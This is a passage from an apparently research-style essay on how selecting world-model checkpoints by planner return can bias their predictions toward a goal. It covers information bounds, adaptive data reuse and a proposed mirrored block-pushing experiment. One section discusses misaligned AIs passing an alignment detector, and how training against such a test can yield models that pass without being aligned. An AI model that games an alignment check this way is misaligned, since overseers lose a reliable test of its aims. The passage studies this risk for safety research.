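The shift grows slowly with the number of models. Comparing 1,000 models instead of 16 less than doubles it, while running 500 trials per model instead of 50 raises it from 0.23 to 0.44. Measuring return over more trials therefore gives the goal more influence over which model the developer keeps.

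A formula from Russo and Zou expresses the same result in bits. If true quality and measurement error are both normal, and $\beta$ is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the error, each score reveals $\tfrac12\ln(1+\beta)$ nats about true quality. With 50 trials, $\beta$ is 4/18, so each score reveals about 0.14 bits and 16 scores together reveal 2.3 bits. Measurement error therefore lowers the limit from 4 bits to 2.3.

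The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and I know of no study that has measured it for any of the seven cases.

Model selection could carry little of the planner's objective, because planning success depends on much besides the world model. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised success on PushT from 12.5% to 67.4% of 144 trials, although the agent followed a single plan in both conditions. The model's highest-scoring plan succeeded about as often as one drawn at random from the search's final candidates. A success rate of this kind measures the search more than the model's predictions.

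### When a few bits matter

All these figures depend on what the candidates are like before selection. Selection cannot produce a harmful trait that none of the candidates has, but if some have it, a few bits of selection can be enough to make it common.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of developers selecting for a good property. Nine in ten of their training ideas produce a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If they try ideas until an AI passes the test, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of ideas produce an aligned AI that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned AI that passes.

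The same arithmetic applies to a harmful trait that helps a model pass. Suppose one world model in ten underestimates a hazard, and these models reach the developer's required return 90% of the time, while the others reach it 10% of the time. Half the accepted models will then underestimate the hazard. Overall, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 attempts on average, and a pass conveys only about 2.5 bits of information.

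The post argues that training against the test would be much worse than selecting by it. In its example, every misaligned AI that fails the test is very close to one that passes, so a gradient could make a failing AI pass without making it aligned. Selection can only choose among models that ordinary training produces, but a gradient can produce models that ordinary training almost never would. This is the main reason to worry more about a planner's loss with no stop-gradient than about a single choice of checkpoint.

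One commenter objected that the post treats the training ideas as independent, although many might succeed or fail together. Checkpoints from one training run have the same problem. If 16 checkpoints share most of their errors, they differ little in bias, so selecting among them has less effect than selecting among 16 independent models.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, so those measures have already influenced the models that developers choose among. Similarly, the routes by which a goal reaches a world model can combine. For example, a value loss could make some candidate models fail to represent a hazard, and selection by return could then favour those models.

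### Reusing the same tests

The post also acknowledges that developers' attempts are rarely independent, because they test a model, change something in response to the result, and test again on the same data. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger by generating 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

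Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training-set correlations into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out data. Each attribute check revealed at most one bit about the held-out set, but the analyst made 10,000 checks.

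Russo and Zou give a general limit on how far such a procedure inflates the winning result. If the errors in the estimates are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average inflation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates. For 16 equally good checkpoints and normal errors of 4.2 points, $I$ is $\ln 16$ and the limit is 10 points. The actual average is 1.77 × 4.2, or about 7.5 points. Real differences between the candidates reduce the inflation. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates of which only one had a true value above zero, and the inflation shrank as that value grew, because the winner depended less on chance.

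Overfitting to held-out recordings fits a model to chance features of those recordings, which may be unrelated to any goal. When the overfitting is to a fixed set of planning tasks, the goal is part of the score, so a developer who tests hundreds of versions on the same 50 starting positions may end up with a model whose errors happen to help the planner from those positions.

Revealing less about each test reduces overfitting. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) identifies this principle in several lines of research. Thresholdout, one of two methods proposed by Dwork and colleagues, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the difference is small, it confirms only that the two agree; otherwise it returns the held-out result with added noise. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the random-label experiment.

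SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of failures. A thousand checks with at most two failures can produce 500,501 different patterns of answers, or about 19 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if any pattern were possible. A world-model developer could similarly check only whether each new version still reaches a minimum planning score, then use prediction error on fixed recordings to choose among the versions that pass.

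Added noise has a similar effect. In a simplified model of an analyst who asks $k$ questions in turn, Russo and Zou show that errors from reusing the data can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ if every answer is exact, but no faster than $k^{1/4}$ if the answers include suitable noise.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

None of the experiments in the table varied the gradients and the selection method separately on the same data while measuring the direction of the errors. A simple simulated task would be enough. A robot pushes a block, and the reward is the distance the block moves to the right. The experimenter records varied behaviour once and adds a mirror image of every recording, so the data favour neither direction. Reversing the reward then makes moving left the goal.

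Each model trains on these recordings, with the reward either as recorded or reversed. Stop-gradients determine which losses reach the encoder and the transition predictor. The experimenter then chooses checkpoints in one of two ways, by prediction error on held-out recordings or by the return that a planner earns. The arguments in earlier sections predict different results:

| Losses that reach the model, besides prediction | Checkpoint chosen by | Expected result when the reward reverses |
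|---|---|---|
| None | Prediction error | No change |
| Reward | Prediction error | No change, though accuracy may be uneven under both rewards |
| Reward and value | Prediction error | Accuracy becomes uneven in different places, with little bias |
| Actor's loss | Prediction error | The bias reverses |
| None | Return | The bias reverses if selection favours biased models |
| Reward and value | Return | Both kinds of change, if the routes combine |

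The row with the actor's loss is a check on the method. If no bias appears even there, the measurements are probably too weak to detect it in the other rows.

To measure bias, the experimenter subtracts the block's actual movement from its predicted movement and averages the signed differences. A positive average means the model overestimates movement to the right. Comparing the average squared error across parts of the table shows whether accuracy is uneven. Both measurements need recordings that were not used in training or selection. For models that predict latent states, the experimenter can recover the block's position as Cheung and He did.

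The return depends on the planner and its scoring rule as well as the model. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* separates these influences by using a fixed pool of plans. Suppose the best plan in the pool leaves the block 2 centimetres from its target. The planner chooses a plan that leaves it 5 centimetres away when scoring the true outcomes, and one that leaves it 9 centimetres away when scoring the model's predictions. The model's predictions then account for 4 of the 7 centimetres lost, and the scoring rule accounts for the other 3. Selecting models only by the loss due to their predictions would show whether a bias comes from the model's effect on the choice of plan.

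The two selection methods should often pick different checkpoints. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* followed LeWorldModel through ten epochs of training on PushT. Prediction error fell by 82%, while the rank correlation between predicted and true plan quality rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. The correlation was 0.31 after the ninth epoch, so a developer who selected by ranking might have kept that checkpoint. The experimenter should also fix the distance to the goal in advance, since Singh found that changing it can reverse the order of the checkpoints.

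*stable-worldmodel* (2026) presents a platform that evaluates several world models under identical planning settings and could support much of this work. With the same expert recordings of PushT, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of tasks and TD-MPC2 in 12%. The paper suggests that TD-MPC2 fails because it generates actions unlike those in the recordings. When a model almost always fails, its returns provide little information for model selection, which is another reason to record varied behaviour as well as expert behaviour.

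The number of models needed depends on how precisely the experimenter measures return. Suppose that overestimating movement to the right has a correlation of 0.3 with return when the goal is to move right, and −0.3 when the goal is to move left. The models chosen for the two goals should then differ in this bias by about 1.06 standard deviations on average. With exact scores, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 14 groups of 16 models, or 224 in total. If each model is instead scored on 50 trials, with the same small differences in true success as before, the experiment requires about 1,200 models. With 500 trials per model, it requires about 320. Lambert and colleagues trained 2,400 PETS models for one comparison, so these numbers are realistic for small models.

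The developer should also vary the length of the planner's search, because a short search could favour optimistic models, as it did for the robot four metres from its target. If the bias appears only with the short search, the developer can remove its cause by improving the planner.

To test whether training produces predictions chosen for their effects, the experimenter would need to train more models with population-based training while their planners act in the simulator, because fixed recordings cannot show this. Half of the runs would use context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tested. The experimenter would then freeze the models and give them a description of what each prediction will cause. If changing only that description changes a model's predictions about the same block, the model has learned to take the effects of its predictions into account.
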